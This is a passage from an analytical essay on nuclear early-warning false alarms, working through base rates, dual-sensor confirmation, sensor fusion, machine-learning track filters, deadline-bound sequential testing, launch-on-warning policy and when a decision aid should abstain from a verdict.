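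Researchers have struggled to quantify this danger. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, estimated that if the superpowers were prepared to launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises. That estimate is probably too high because, as Barrett and colleagues indicate, it counted unresolved routine warning conferences as possible signs of attack. For their own model, Barrett and colleagues had no historical case of leaders receiving a top-level false warning during a US-Russian crisis, so they treated every probability of a launch, from zero to 100 per cent, as equally likely.

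Blair concluded in 2007 that good relations made both countries more willing to discount a warning, but that the risk of a mistaken launch "would spike upwards" in a confrontation. An aid can limit that rise if named officials set its base rate using information from outside the warning system, such as troop movements or diplomatic reports. Each change should expire after a fixed time unless the officials renew it. The aid should also express the base rate in terms that people can judge. At 1,000 events a year, a base rate of 1 per cent implies a 56 per cent chance of an attack within 30 days, the length of time American forces spent on heightened alert over Cuba in 1962. An official who finds that too high should choose a lower base rate before the next alarm.

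## Checking a warning against independent evidence

When a fault makes harmless data look like a massive attack, a higher threshold cannot remove the false alarm, but a second sensor can if the fault does not affect it too. For this reason, dual phenomenology requires two types of sensor that use different physics to both report an attack. For example, an infrared satellite may register sunlight on a cloud as a missile's engine, but radar would not detect a missile.

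### What a second sensor adds

Suppose the warning system in the numerical example gains a second sensor, also with a d′ of 4, whose errors are independent of the first sensor's. The aid raises an alarm only when both sensors' readings exceed a threshold of 3.

Each sensor catches 84.1 per cent of attacks, so two independent sensors both catch 0.841 × 0.841, or 71 per cent. Each reads above 3 in 0.135 per cent of harmless events, so both do in 0.00135 × 0.00135, or 1.8 in a million. If one event in a million is an attack, a million events produce on average 0.71 real joint alarms and 1.8 false ones, so 28 per cent of joint alarms are real.

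| Alarm rule | Attacks caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor above 3 | 84% | about 1.3 a year | 1 in 1,600 |
| One sensor above 4.9 | 18% | one in about 2,100 years | 28% |
| Both sensors above 3 | 71% | one in about 550 years | 28% |
| Both above 3, with a shared fault once in 10,000 events | 71% | one in about 10 years | 0.7% |

A single sensor would need a threshold of 4.9 for its alarms to be as reliable, and it would then miss 82 per cent of attacks. Agreement is worth more than a stronger reading because the second sensor rarely repeats the first one's mistakes. When both sensors fire, the second multiplies the odds of an attack by

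(share of the attacks caught by the first that the second also catches) / (share of the first's false alarms that the second repeats)

In the example this is 0.841 / 0.00135, or about 620.

If the second sensor detects nothing, the odds of an attack fall by a factor of about six, but only if the sensor was working and covering the right area. According to Hayes, Strategic Command's 2011 instruction rates infrared and radar coverage by colour, and a system is green if it covers at least 75 per cent of the threat area. A green radar system could therefore leave up to a quarter of the area uncovered. With a gap that large, detecting nothing divides the odds by less than three, and by even less if the attacker knows where the gap is. An aid should distinguish between a sensor that has checked the area and found nothing and one that is not working or not covering the area. The Gettysburg's crew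 could not make this distinction when their identification equipment failed.

### When one cause affects both sensors

A common-cause failure is one fault that makes several supposedly independent sources wrong together. The last row of the table adds a fault that pushes both sensors over the threshold once in 10,000 events. This lowers the share of joint alarms that are real from 28 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. The second sensor now repeats 7 per cent of the first one's false alarms, so its agreement multiplies the odds that the alarm is real by only 12.

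In the example, firing an interceptor requires a 20 per cent probability of attack, which a joint alarm would meet only without the shared fault. At the crisis base rate of 1 per cent, the fault raises the share of joint alarms that are false from one in 3,900 to one in 71. A third sensor with the same weakness would not help, because the fault would trigger all three and the third sensor would also miss some real attacks.

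The probability stays above 20 per cent only if the shared fault occurs no more than about once in a million events, or once in 1,000 years. Confirming such a low rate from experience would take about 3,000 years without a failure, so designers have to look for shared causes by tracing what the sensors have in common.

On 23 May 1967, a single solar storm disrupted all three widely separated sites of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, the American radar network covering the polar approaches, because they all relied on radio waves. Commanders thought the Soviet Union was jamming the radars and put additional forces in a "ready to launch" status, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2016). Then the Air Force's solar forecasters reported the storm, and NORAD learned that all three sites were in sunlight. The interference also faded as the sun's radio emissions did. The alerted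 aircraft stayed on the ground, according to UCAR's *1967 solar storm nearly took U.S. to brink of war*.

Sensors that use different physics can still depend on the same computer. Hart and Goldwater explain that in 1980 the satellites and the Pave Paws radar, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent data directly to all four main command posts. All other sensors reported only to NORAD, which analysed their data and passed on the results. A fault in NORAD's computers could therefore have corrupted the radar confirmation of an ICBM attack, leaving the other command posts with only the satellites as an independent check.

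A harmless rocket can also be a common cause of warnings from several sensors, even when the sensors rely on different physics. A satellite launch produces both heat and a radar track, as did the missiles the Soviet Union fired for training in March 1980. Assessors need other evidence to judge whether such a rocket is part of an attack.

### Separate verdicts or one fused verdict

A warning system can analyze the data from each type of sensor separately and raise the alarm when the results agree, or it can fuse the data from all the sensors to produce a single result. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, write that fusion reduces the effect of noise or errors in any one sensor, continues to work when one fails, and speeds up detection.

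If the software in the example adds the two readings, some of the noise cancels out and the combined d′ rises to 4 × √2, or about 5.7. The table compares this design with separate verdicts when both are set to give the same rate of false alarms from ordinary noise.

| | Separate verdicts, both above 3 | Readings added together |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 71% | 85% |
| Attacks caught with one sensor known to be out of service | None | 26% |
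| Alarms that are real, with ordinary noise only | 28% | 32% |
| Alarms that are real, if each sensor has its own fault once in 10,000 events | 25% | 0.4% |
| Alarms that are real, if both share a fault once in 10,000 events | 0.7% | 0.8% |

Fusion, which adds the two sensors' readings together, performs better than separate verdicts until one sensor breaks. If a fault produces an enormous reading, that reading can dominate the sum and override the working sensor. With separate verdicts, the broken sensor still contributes only one verdict, however large its reading. Neither design protects against a fault that affects both sensors.

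Better fusion software would limit the influence of each sensor. If a sensor gives a false extreme reading once in 10,000 events, that reading should multiply the odds of an attack by at most about 10,000. A reading of 0 from the other sensor divides the odds by about 3,000, so the two readings together roughly triple them, which is far too little to justify an alarm. But the designers can set this limit correctly only if they know how often the sensor fails.

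Richter and Tom are more concerned about what people can check. To apply dual phenomenology, a command centre must know which sensor produced each piece of data, and combining the data into one verdict can obscure this. A score of 99 per cent could mean that both sensors detected the missile, or that one detected it very clearly and the other detected nothing. An operator with minutes left may accept a high-confidence combined verdict instead of waiting for two separate assessments.

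An aid can provide both a fused score and a separate verdict for each sensor type. It could use the fused score for minor early steps, such as alerting a duty crew, and require the separate verdicts to agree before recommending anything that people cannot undo. Peck mentions no separate verdicts when describing the fusion tool that the Defense Innovation Unit wants. Because the tool would fuse intelligence reports as well as sensor data, its score might already reflect a report that the enemy is mobilising. A commander who then treated the crisis as further reason to believe the warning would count the same evidence twice.

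### What is known about China's safeguards

Richter and Tom judge that China's early warning posture "likely lacks" dual phenomenology safeguards, although China operates the infrared satellites and large radars needed for them. They rely mainly on publications by Chinese military and technical experts. Several groups linked to China's People's Liberation Army have worked on fusing sensor data to recognise missiles, in some cases with AI. One group, associated with a missile test complex in Xinjiang, wanted to make detection faster and more automatic.

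Other evidence suggests that China gives priority to speed. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the writers, unlike American military analysts, worried mainly about false negatives, or misses. More recently, the head of a Rocket Force research office received praise for removing security measures that slowed down command and control.

Chinese experts recognise the danger of false alarms. A 2021 article in the *PLA Daily* used the alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation, and air force researchers have studied what causes errors in infrared satellite detection. But most of the remedies they propose are technical. One method removes random noise by combining several scans before declaring a detection. If all the scans come from one sensor, the method would not correct for a persistent source of error, such as the sunlight that produced five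 missile reports in 1983.

Richter and Tom acknowledge that secrecy makes a high-confidence judgement difficult. They would think a safeguard more likely if fused results only advised the people assessing a warning, if separate algorithms assessed each type of sensor, or if leaders discussed false alarms more. They find few of these signs in Chinese publications.

That absence is weak evidence, because a government would have little reason to publish its rules for confirming a nuclear attack. Research on fusion also shows what engineers want to build, which may differ from what officers must check before a launch. A Chinese analyst who read only the Pentagon's request for a fusion tool could wrongly conclude the same about the United States, which does require dual phenomenology. The emphasis on speed is stronger evidence, but it is far from enough to show that China would retaliate on a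 single sensor's report.

Cruise missiles and bombers are harder for any country to confirm this way because they give off much less heat than ballistic missiles. Richter and Tom think China wants to detect them mainly to shoot them down, rather than to trigger a nuclear response.

### Using machine learning to reject false tracks

Software can also reduce the number of detections people have to check. Sodders (2023) reports in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that US Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. These figures imply only about five real events a month, but Hayes cites at least six missiles in a single quiet shift, so the two counts must cover different things.

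The Space Force funded a project to reduce the false tracks with machine learning. The software compares features such as speed, altitude and motion with those of past events. Sodders reports that in a proof-of-concept study of more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it could remove 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding any real event. *Ground Systems*, a page by the developer, Northrop Grumman, puts the reduction at 70 per cent. Both figures come from the project's development and don't measure its performance in service.

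A filter that removes 80 per cent of false tracks and keeps every real one would cut 6,500 monthly events to about 1,300 and multiply by five the odds that a remaining track is real. That would save operators a lot of work, but an independent sensor multiplies the odds by 620 in the example, and by 12 even with the shared fault. The filter re-examines the same infrared data, so it cannot serve as the second source that dual phenomenology requires.

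The filter discarded no real events in the study, but this is limited evidence of its reliability because the study may have included few of them. If the study had the same mix of tracks as the live system, only about 83 tracks were real. A filter that wrongly discards 3.5 per cent of real events would still have a 5 per cent chance of keeping all 83. The developers may have added more real tracks from their archives, which would strengthen the result, but none of these would have shown a nuclear attack on the United States.

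It is also unclear what happens to a track the software doubts. Sodders describes a reduction in the false events shown to operators. But John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman, told C4ISRNET that the system would still show a doubtful track to an operator, who would decide. Showing the track is safer, because the operator can catch a real missile that the software has misjudged, but it saves operators less work.

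The software also needs retraining as weapons and sensors change. Stengel said that developers would have to add new foreign weapons to the training data. By October 2026, the Space Force had retired the last two satellites of its 1970s-era Defense Support Program and was preparing to field a new warning network (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). A filter trained on data from older satellites may not recognise the false tracks that new ones produce.

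More sensitive equipment can make the problem worse. Stengel warned that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment, says its new ground software, FORGE, detects faster and tracks longer. An executive at the contractor SciTec told SpaceWar that techniques including AI were "dramatically increasing the sensitivity of the system", apparently meaning that it could detect fainter signals, which is different from a higher d′. Neither account of FORGE gives a false-track rate.

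Machine learning might be more valuable for detecting faulty sensors. Agahi suggests that it could look for unusual patterns in their readings, but gives no results. In the example, a monitor that caught nine out of 10 shared faults would raise the share of joint alarms that are real from 0.7 to about 6 per cent. Jamming or damage from an attack could also make sensors behave strangely, so disconnecting a suspect sensor might hide the attack. The monitor should instead flag the suspected fault and leave the data in view.

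### Asking whether the attack makes sense

Assessors can also check whether the size and pattern of a reported attack are plausible. Petrov did this when he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. The result of such a check has a likelihood ratio, as a sensor reading does. Suppose half of all false alarms show five missiles or fewer, but only one real attack in 20 would begin that way. A report that small then divides the odds of an attack by 10.

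This check depends on knowing how an enemy would attack, and the enemy can change its plan. A state that expected its opponent to dismiss small attacks might first fire a few missiles at the leadership or the command posts. If half of real attacks began that way, and half of false alarms also showed only a few missiles, a report of a few missiles would not help distinguish between the two. An aid that still divided the odds of a real attack by 10 after such a report would help the attacker.

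False warnings can look plausible. The random missile numbers of June 1980 were easy to recognise as an error, but the simulated attack of November 1979 could look convincing. A hacker trying to create a false warning would also try to make it convincing.

Unfamiliar weapons are another difficulty. According to Hart and Goldwater, the satellites compared each infrared signal with those of previously observed Soviet missiles, so a new type might not have matched. The senators thought checklists would be very useful under the pressure of a real attack, but doubted that anyone could write one for every possible scenario. They also asked whether training gave controllers the right balance between following a checklist and using their own judgement.

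*A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) proposes an algorithm, trained on past false alerts, that would look for evidence that an alert is false. In a crisis, this could give leaders an argument that nobody else was making. But there are few serious false alarms to train it on, and an algorithm trained only on false alarms cannot identify which of their features a real attack would share. Leaders would also need to know that the algorithm was designed to present only the case that the alert is false.

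A plausibility check should adjust the estimated probability of an attack and prompt people to look for more evidence, but it should not cancel an alarm by itself. The aid should also state its reason, such as "only five missiles reported", so that an officer who knows of a new enemy tactic can overrule it.

### Requirements for the aid

The aid should record the sensor, time and route of each input, and any software that processed it. Otherwise it may count one report twice. Hayes describes how the American system sends the same data over fast and slow links, in case one fails, and then deletes the duplicate. Crews can also release a single missile event under two track numbers, and the 2011 instruction required them to cancel one immediately. A theatre warning cannot confirm a strategic one if both came from the same satellite.

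Test data must stay separate from live data from the sensor to the display. NORAD's separate test site addressed the risk from software under development, but test data can also enter live systems at other points. Hartinger reported that during one test, an operator's error led to a switch being set wrongly at a satellite ground station in Australia, which then transmitted test data as real, though the test team noticed. Test messages should have a format that live displays reject, so that safety does not depend on a switch. According to Hart and Goldwater, after the 1980 alarms NORAD also installed an alert that would go off in its own command post if its equipment transmitted a message giving numbers of attacking missiles.

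The aid should not count two models trained on the same data as two independent sources. If the second model repeats half of the first one's false alarms, its agreement can at most double the estimated odds of an attack. Separate models for each sensor type, as Richter and Tom suggest, would be more independent. But without recordings of a real nuclear attack, both models may have to learn from the same simulations, and an error in those simulations could make both wrong. Before relying on their agreement, designers should run both models on the same harmless events and count how many false alarms they share.

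## Deciding whether to wait as time runs out

A second sensor helps only if its report arrives in time. In the minutes between the satellite's report and the radar's, someone has to decide whether to act or wait. Statisticians have studied a simpler version of this choice since the Second World War.

### Testing evidence as it arrives

During World War II, an American officer complained that firing thousands of rounds to test a new method was wasteful, since an experienced observer could often see the answer after a few hundred. The mathematician Abraham Wald solved the problem with a sequential test, which adds up the evidence as it arrives and stops once the total favors either conclusion strongly enough.

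The test multiplies together the likelihood ratios of all the observations so far and compares the result with two bounds. If the designers will accept false alarms in a share α of harmless events and misses in a share β of attacks, the bounds are approximately

upper bound = (1 − β) / α

lower bound = β / (1 − α)

The aid reports an attack if the evidence reaches the upper bound, reports no attack if it reaches the lower bound, and otherwise waits for more evidence.

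Suppose a radar scans once a minute and each scan is right 80 per cent of the time. Each scan that indicates an attack multiplies the likelihood ratio by four, and each scan that indicates no attack divides it by four. If the designers accept a miss in one of 65 attacks and a false alarm in one of 65 cases without an attack, the bounds are 64 and 1/64, so the aid stops when one kind of result outnumbers the other by three. This takes fewer than five scans on average. A test that always took nine scans and went with the majority would be wrong slightly more often, about one time in 50.

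This efficiency depends on each scan being independent evidence. An aid that treated Petrov's five false reports as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of four, would have crossed the upper bound at the third report.

Wald's test also has no time limit. In the radar example, the aid would still be undecided after eight minutes about 11 per cent of the time, and a missile might land before the aid reached either bound.

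### Adding a deadline

In *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, Frazier and Yu work out the best policy for choosing between two hypotheses before a deadline, which may be fixed or uncertain. A wrong choice carries a penalty of one unit, each moment of delay adds a small penalty, and missing the deadline carries a separate penalty.

Frazier and Yu reason backwards from the deadline. At the last moment, a pure guess has an expected loss of half a unit, so guessing is better than missing the deadline if the penalty for missing it is at least that large. One step earlier, another observation is worth having only if the two hypotheses are almost equally likely, because otherwise it could not change the choice. With more time left, there are more observations to come, and waiting makes sense over a wider range of probabilities. Frazier and Yu prove that this range never widens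 as time passes. Its two bounds eventually meet.

In their simulations, the waiting range narrowed sooner when the deadline was uncertain, since time might run out at any moment. A larger penalty for missing the deadline had the same effect. If the penalty is less than half a unit, however, the range may widen as the deadline approaches. Someone who is very unsure may then do better to let time run out than to risk a wrong choice.

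Frazier and Yu treat the two errors as equally bad, so their bounds meet at 50 per cent. A president who applied their rule literally with seconds left would retaliate if the probability of an attack were 51 per cent. When one error is worse than the other, the bounds meet at the threshold for acting, p* = C / (C + B), where C is the harm of acting on a false alarm and B is the benefit of acting on a real attack.

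The next table shows this for an interceptor, again with C and B in the ratio 1 to 4. Each scan is right 80 per cent of the time. If the attack is real, waiting for each scan reduces the interceptor's benefit by 5 per cent of its original value.

| Scans still to come | Give up on firing below | Wait between | Fire above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.7% | 1.7% and 62% | 62% |
| One | 6.5% | 6.5% and 47% | 47% |
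| None | 22% | No longer possible | 22% |

The evidence needed to fire falls as time runs out, but never below p*, which itself rises slightly, from 20 to 22 per cent, because a later shot is worth less. For retaliation, with C 1,000 times B, the bounds would meet at 99.9 per cent, so a president who was 51 per cent sure when time ran out should not launch.

*Balancing Suspense and Surprise* (2016), a paper on timely decisions, points out that earlier models drew the deadline independently of which hypothesis was true. In attack warning, the deadline depends on whether the attack is real, because a missile can land only if one has been launched. A president who lets the deadline pass loses nothing if the warning is false. If it is true, the president loses the chance to launch before impact, which is also what happens after a decision to hold fire. Missing the deadline therefore carries no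 separate penalty that would push the president towards launching.

Marsh observes that if the system predicts an impact in 10 minutes and officers are still conferring after 15, there was probably no launch. An aid should therefore keep tracking the time after the predicted impact and lower its estimate of the probability of an attack if nothing has landed.

### What eight minutes of waiting is worth

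In the numerical example, an alarm at a threshold of 2 during a crisis has a 30 per cent chance of being real. Suppose a radar with the same error rates will report in eight minutes. It confirms 97.7 per cent of real attacks and 2.3 per cent of false alarms, so it will confirm about 31 per cent of these alarms. The probability of an attack rises to 95 per cent if the radar confirms the alarm and falls to 1 per cent if it does not.

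The check is worth waiting for only if its result could change what people do.

| Action | Probability needed | Now (30%) | Radar confirms (95%) | Radar does not confirm (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a duty crew to check | 0.001% | Act | Act | Act |
| Send people to shelters | 0.1% | Act | Act | Act |
| Fire an interceptor | 20% | Act | Act | Do not act |
| Retaliate | 99.9% | Do not act | Do not act | Do not act |

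People should go to the shelters immediately, since even a 1 per cent chance of an attack justifies sheltering. Retaliation is unjustified whatever the radar shows. A second independent confirmation of the same quality would raise the probability of an attack to 99.88 per cent, still just short of the level needed to justify retaliation.

Only the interceptor decision depends on the radar. Let P be the present probability of an attack, h the share of real attacks that the radar confirms, f the share of false alarms that it confirms, and D the harm caused by the delay if the attack is real. Waiting and firing only on confirmation is better than firing now if

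(1 − P) × (1 − f) × C > P × [(1 − h) × B + h × D]

The left side is the harm avoided when the radar exposes a false alarm. The right side is the benefit lost when the radar misses a real attack, plus the harm from responding late to the attacks it confirms. With the example's figures, the condition becomes

C > 0.01 × B + 0.43 × D

For the interceptor, B is four times C, so waiting is better as long as the delay reduces the interceptor's benefit by less than about 55 per cent. If the delay doesn't reduce the benefit at all, waiting is worth 1.17 and firing at once is worth 0.51, in units of the harm from a mistaken shot. If the missile will be out of reach in eight minutes, the crew should fire now.

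These results assume that the radar's errors are independent of the first sensor's. If three in ten of the false alarms instead came from real but harmless rockets, which the radar would also detect, a confirmation would raise the probability of an attack to only 57 per cent, rather than 95 per cent.

The aid can help by showing when the next evidence is due, how each possible result would change the probability of an attack, and when each response will stop being possible. A single countdown to impact shows none of this and may make people feel they must choose a response before it reaches zero.

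### How often an alarm would outlast the time available

In the 1980s several researchers tried to estimate how often leaders would reach the deadline with an alarm still unresolved. They compared the time officers need to establish that an alarm is false with the time left before a retaliatory launch becomes impossible.

The models divide launch on warning into two rules. Under one, leaders can consider launching after a report from a single type of sensor. Under the other, called "launch under attack" in some of the models, two types must report an attack. The stricter rule takes longer to satisfy, since Marsh estimates that the second type of sensor detects a missile 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after launch. That leaves the president 17.5 to 20.5 minutes to decide if the missile is an ICBM. If it is a submarine missile with a 12-minute flight, the president has at most 2.5 minutes and possibly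 none, even if American missiles can launch within three minutes of the order.

Wallace and colleagues concluded from such a model that the superpowers would have almost no time to distinguish a false alarm from an attack unless they adopted the single-sensor rule. The researchers saw evidence that both governments expected to be forced to adopt it in a serious crisis. Their estimate of a severe false alarm in about half of lengthy crises depends on the assumption that the superpowers would do so.

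Barrett and colleagues reproduce the decision times used in this work and assume an alarm takes, on average, one to six minutes to resolve, most likely 3.5. They also assume resolution times follow an exponential distribution, in which most alarms are resolved quickly but a few take much longer. The share still unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/y), where y is the average resolution time. The table applies this formula to the best-guess decision times for the United States, with y set to 3.5 minutes.

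| Apparent attack | Sensor types required | Time to decide | Alarms still unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM | Two | 15.25 minutes | 1.3% |
| ICBM | One | 20.25 minutes | 0.3% |
| Submarine missile | Two | None | 100% |
| Submarine missile | One | 3.25 minutes | 40% |

The estimate for a whole crisis depends heavily on the few alarms that look like submarine attacks, for which the decision time in the model is three minutes or less. In 1983 NORAD held 255 conferences on possible threats, or about 21 every 30 days. If all 21 alarms looked like ICBM attacks, the chance that at least one would outlast the decision time under the single-sensor rule would be about 6 per cent. If two of the 21 looked like submarine attacks instead, the chance would be about 65 per cent.

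An unresolved alarm does not necessarily lead to war, though. Marsh criticises an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey, two of Wallace's co-authors, for making retaliation automatic once the deadline passes. That model treats any situation that officers cannot show to be harmless as a threat. Marsh argues that people make the decision at every stage and can decline to launch. The models are more useful as estimates of how often a president would have to decide without knowing whether an alarm was real.

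By Marsh's estimates, a second sensor could greatly reduce the risk of accidental war. NORAD recorded about one serious false alarm a year, so if a president launched on a single-sensor report, the expected wait for an accidental war could be as short as one year. Under the two-sensor rule, an accidental launch would require a second false alarm to begin within 27 minutes of the first, leaving three minutes to launch before an ICBM's predicted impact. At one alarm a year, the expected wait for that coincidence is at least 19,467 years.

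That figure holds only if the alarms are independent. The shared fault in the numerical example would shorten the wait for a false joint alarm to about 10 years.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, assume that Russia and the United States require warnings from two types of sensor in calm periods but from only one in a crisis. Across both, they estimate an average risk of 2 per cent a year that either country launches because of a false warning, with a median of 0.9 per cent and a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. The average falls to 1 per cent if leaders would never believe a warning in calm periods.

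The range matters more than the average, as the paper advises. Its false-alarm rates come from 1977 to 1983, and it has almost no data on leaders' willingness to launch. History does not narrow the range much either, because a constant risk of 2 per cent a year would still give a 47 per cent chance of 37 years without such a war.

### The dispute over launch on warning

The original case for launch on warning was that silos and command posts were vulnerable. In the 1970s, American officials feared that Soviet land-based missiles could destroy so many American silos and command posts in a surprise attack that the United States could not retaliate. An enemy that expected American missiles to launch before its own warheads arrived would gain less from attacking.

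Supporters of launch on warning valued its deterrent effect. In 1970 Harold Brown, later Carter's defense secretary, thought the possibility of such a launch made attacking U.S. silos risky and unattractive for the Soviet Union, according to the National Security Archive (2019). The science adviser Richard Garwin also saw the option as a way to strengthen deterrence. President Reagan said in a directive that the United States should not rely on it irrevocably but should leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about how the United States would respond.

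Others thought the danger of a mistake outweighed these benefits. In 1960 officials studying air and missile defense for the National Security Council noted that bombers could be recalled but missiles could not, and considered it essential not to launch missiles on a false warning. Paul Nitze, a veteran official, said launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. A witness recalled that Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, swore the United States would never launch on warning, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure enough survived.

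In 1979, William Odom, the White House aide who handled that year's false alarm, also questioned the option's military value. He thought the warning systems were not good enough to establish that the silos were under attack. The American missiles would hit Soviet silos that were already empty, and their explosions could destroy American warheads arriving in a later strike.

Whether the silos are still so vulnerable is disputed. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu et al., 2023) cites simulations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles would probably survive a first strike. It also cites an analysis that the United States would have more warheads per target after a Russian attack than before it, because Russia would have emptied many of its own silos. American and Russian generals quoted by Common Dreams (2015) argue more broadly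 that giving up launch on warning would not undermine deterrence, because both countries have forces designed to survive a first strike.

If submarines can retaliate either way, launching before impact rather than afterwards adds only the silo missiles that the attack would have destroyed, and some of their best targets may be gone. The benefit of launching early, B, is therefore small. If the harm of a mistaken launch, C, is 10,000 times B instead of 1,000 times, the probability of a real attack needed to justify launching, p*, rises from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. B is larger for a state without submarines at sea, but that does not make an unreliable warning more accurate.

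The deterrence argument concerns what an enemy believes before attacking, so it can justify keeping the enemy uncertain without justifying a launch once a warning arrives. In practice, keeping the enemy uncertain is hard to separate from being inclined to launch, because a credible launch option needs plans, training and forces that are ready to fire within minutes. Blair (2014) cites General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, to explain why a president in a crisis would need far more will to withhold an attack than to authorise one. Brown at first supported an option that used only land-based missiles, but Strategic Air Command persuaded him to include bombers and submarines, so even a first response could have been very large.

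Critics of a change in policy also worry that countries which took their missiles off alert would race to put them back on in a crisis. The generals answer that a country whose forces can survive an attack does not need to join such a race. Their argument is persuasive only if both governments trust their submarines and the communications that reach them. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) adds that American restraint might discourage China from putting its own missiles on alert. It also warns that false alarms are more common in the early years of a new warning system, such as the one China is building.

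Submarines that survive an attack still need an order to fire. If the attack kills the president or cuts communications, their weapons may be useless, and an enemy who expects this may be more willing to strike first. This problem is the best remaining argument for deciding early, and a delayed order is meant to solve it.

### Ways to gain time

Some protective steps make it safer to wait. If the president moves to an airborne command post and the bombers leave their bases, an attack can destroy less of the country's ability to retaliate, so D is smaller. Both steps are reversible. Bombers can even fly towards their targets and turn back, but an adversary may see them coming and respond before they turn around.

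Governments can also lengthen warning times in advance. Barrett and colleagues modelled the effect of keeping Russian and American submarines far enough from each other's coasts that their missiles would take as long to arrive as ICBMs. The median risk of a mistaken launch fell from 0.9 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent if one country moved its submarines and to 0.3 per cent if both did. The other country would have to believe that the submarines had moved, which would be hard to verify because submarines are designed to avoid detection.

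The same model was used to test a proposal by Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, to take missiles off alert part of the time without revealing when, so that an attacker could never be sure of finding them unready. The risk fell by about half when both countries did this half the time, which follows almost directly from the assumption that a country never launches on a false warning while its alert is lowered. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) points out that analysts would need to examine whether either measure made deliberate nuclear war more likely before recommending it.

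Falcone and colleagues favour separating the order to strike from its execution. They credit this idea, "decide under attack", to Admiral James Winnefeld, a former commander of NORAD. A president who received a warning could order some or all nuclear forces to carry out a delayed strike, and would cancel the order if the warning proved false. If the attack was real and the president died or lost contact, the forces would still carry out the strike. The president could, for example, ready submarines and land-based missiles but keep the bombers on the ground to limit escalation.

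They expect this to relieve the pressure to decide before the first warhead lands. It would also give officers time to check for further sensor reports or confirmed impacts. An enemy could no longer hope to prevent retaliation by confusing the president with false data during a real attack. A terrorist group that faked an attack would be less likely to provoke an immediate launch.

Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary might fake convincing signals on several systems, wait for the president to give the order, and then disrupt communications so that nobody could cancel it. They reply that the delay allows time to find another channel, and that more channels would be working because no warheads had landed. This reply is reasonable for an isolated fault, but less so for a skilled attacker who has prepared to block the cancellation.

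Under the proposal, a communications failure could also cause a launch, because forces would fire unless a cancellation reached them. Normally, they do not fire unless they receive a launch order. In the numerical example, if the president gives a delayed order when the probability of an attack is 30 per cent, and cancellation fails one time in 100, the order has a 0.7 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. With C at 1,000 times B, the order is worthwhile only if cancellation fails less than once in about 2,300 attempts, even if the country could not otherwise retaliate at all. If the president waits for the radar to confirm the attack before giving the order, the limit rises to one failure in 54 attempts.

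Cancellation can fail even if the radios work, because someone must first establish that the warning was false and persuade the president. A president who thinks the order is reversible might also give it on weaker evidence than an immediate launch would require. The delay does not save a silo missile that is destroyed before its launch time, so the proposal protects the president's authority to retaliate better than it protects the silos.

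A safer version would let the order lapse unless a surviving commander confirmed it after sensors had detected nuclear explosions. A lost message would then prevent a launch, as it does now. This version would be a weaker deterrent against an enemy that believed it could kill or isolate every such commander, and governments would have to decide in advance who had the authority to confirm. With either version, the aid should keep checking the original warning after the president gives the order, and send any correction directly to everyone who could cancel or confirm the order.

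## When the aid should decline to give a verdict

If the aid can only show "attack" or "no attack" while people wait for the next sensor report, it will label an alarm with a 30 per cent chance of being real "no attack", because that is more likely, and people may stop looking. An aid that can abstain would instead report that the evidence does not support either verdict.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, an engineer who studied machines for recognising printed characters, worked out when such a machine should refuse to answer. In the simplest version of his rule, a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs a fixed amount, A. If P is the probability of an attack, the answer "attack" has an expected cost of 1 − P and the answer "no attack" has an expected cost of P. The cheapest choice is therefore

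"attack" if P > 1 − A

"no attack" if P < A

no verdict in between

If A is 0.1, the aid answers only when the probability is above 90 per cent or below 10 per cent. If A is 0.5 or more, it always answers, because the more likely answer is wrong at most half the time.

In the numerical example, the aid gives no verdict on the crisis alarm, which has a 30 per cent chance of being real. Answering "no attack" would have an expected loss of 0.3, three times the loss from abstaining. Eight minutes later, the radar either raises the probability to 95 per cent or lowers it to 1 per cent. The aid can give a verdict in either case, and overall it will be wrong about 2 per cent of the time.

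The aid does not need an exact probability to decide whether to give a verdict. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that any estimate above the upper limit leads to the same answer, so an error matters only if it moves the estimate across a limit. But *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are badly wrong.

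Abstaining more often reduces errors, but with diminishing returns. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) recounts this result of Chow's. The table shows it for the single sensor with a d′ of 4 and 1,000 events, ten of which are attacks (the crisis base rate of 1 per cent).

| Limits for a verdict | Events without a verdict | Attacks among them | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the aid always answers) | 0 | 0 | 2.8 |
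| 10% and 90% | 7.5 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 1% and 99% | 28 | 5.9 | 0.2 |

The first 7.5 abstentions prevent about 1.9 wrong verdicts, and the next 21 prevent only 0.7 more. With limits of 10 and 90 per cent, 40 per cent of the events without a verdict are real attacks, so it would be a serious mistake to take "inconclusive" to mean "probably nothing".

### When one error is worse than the other

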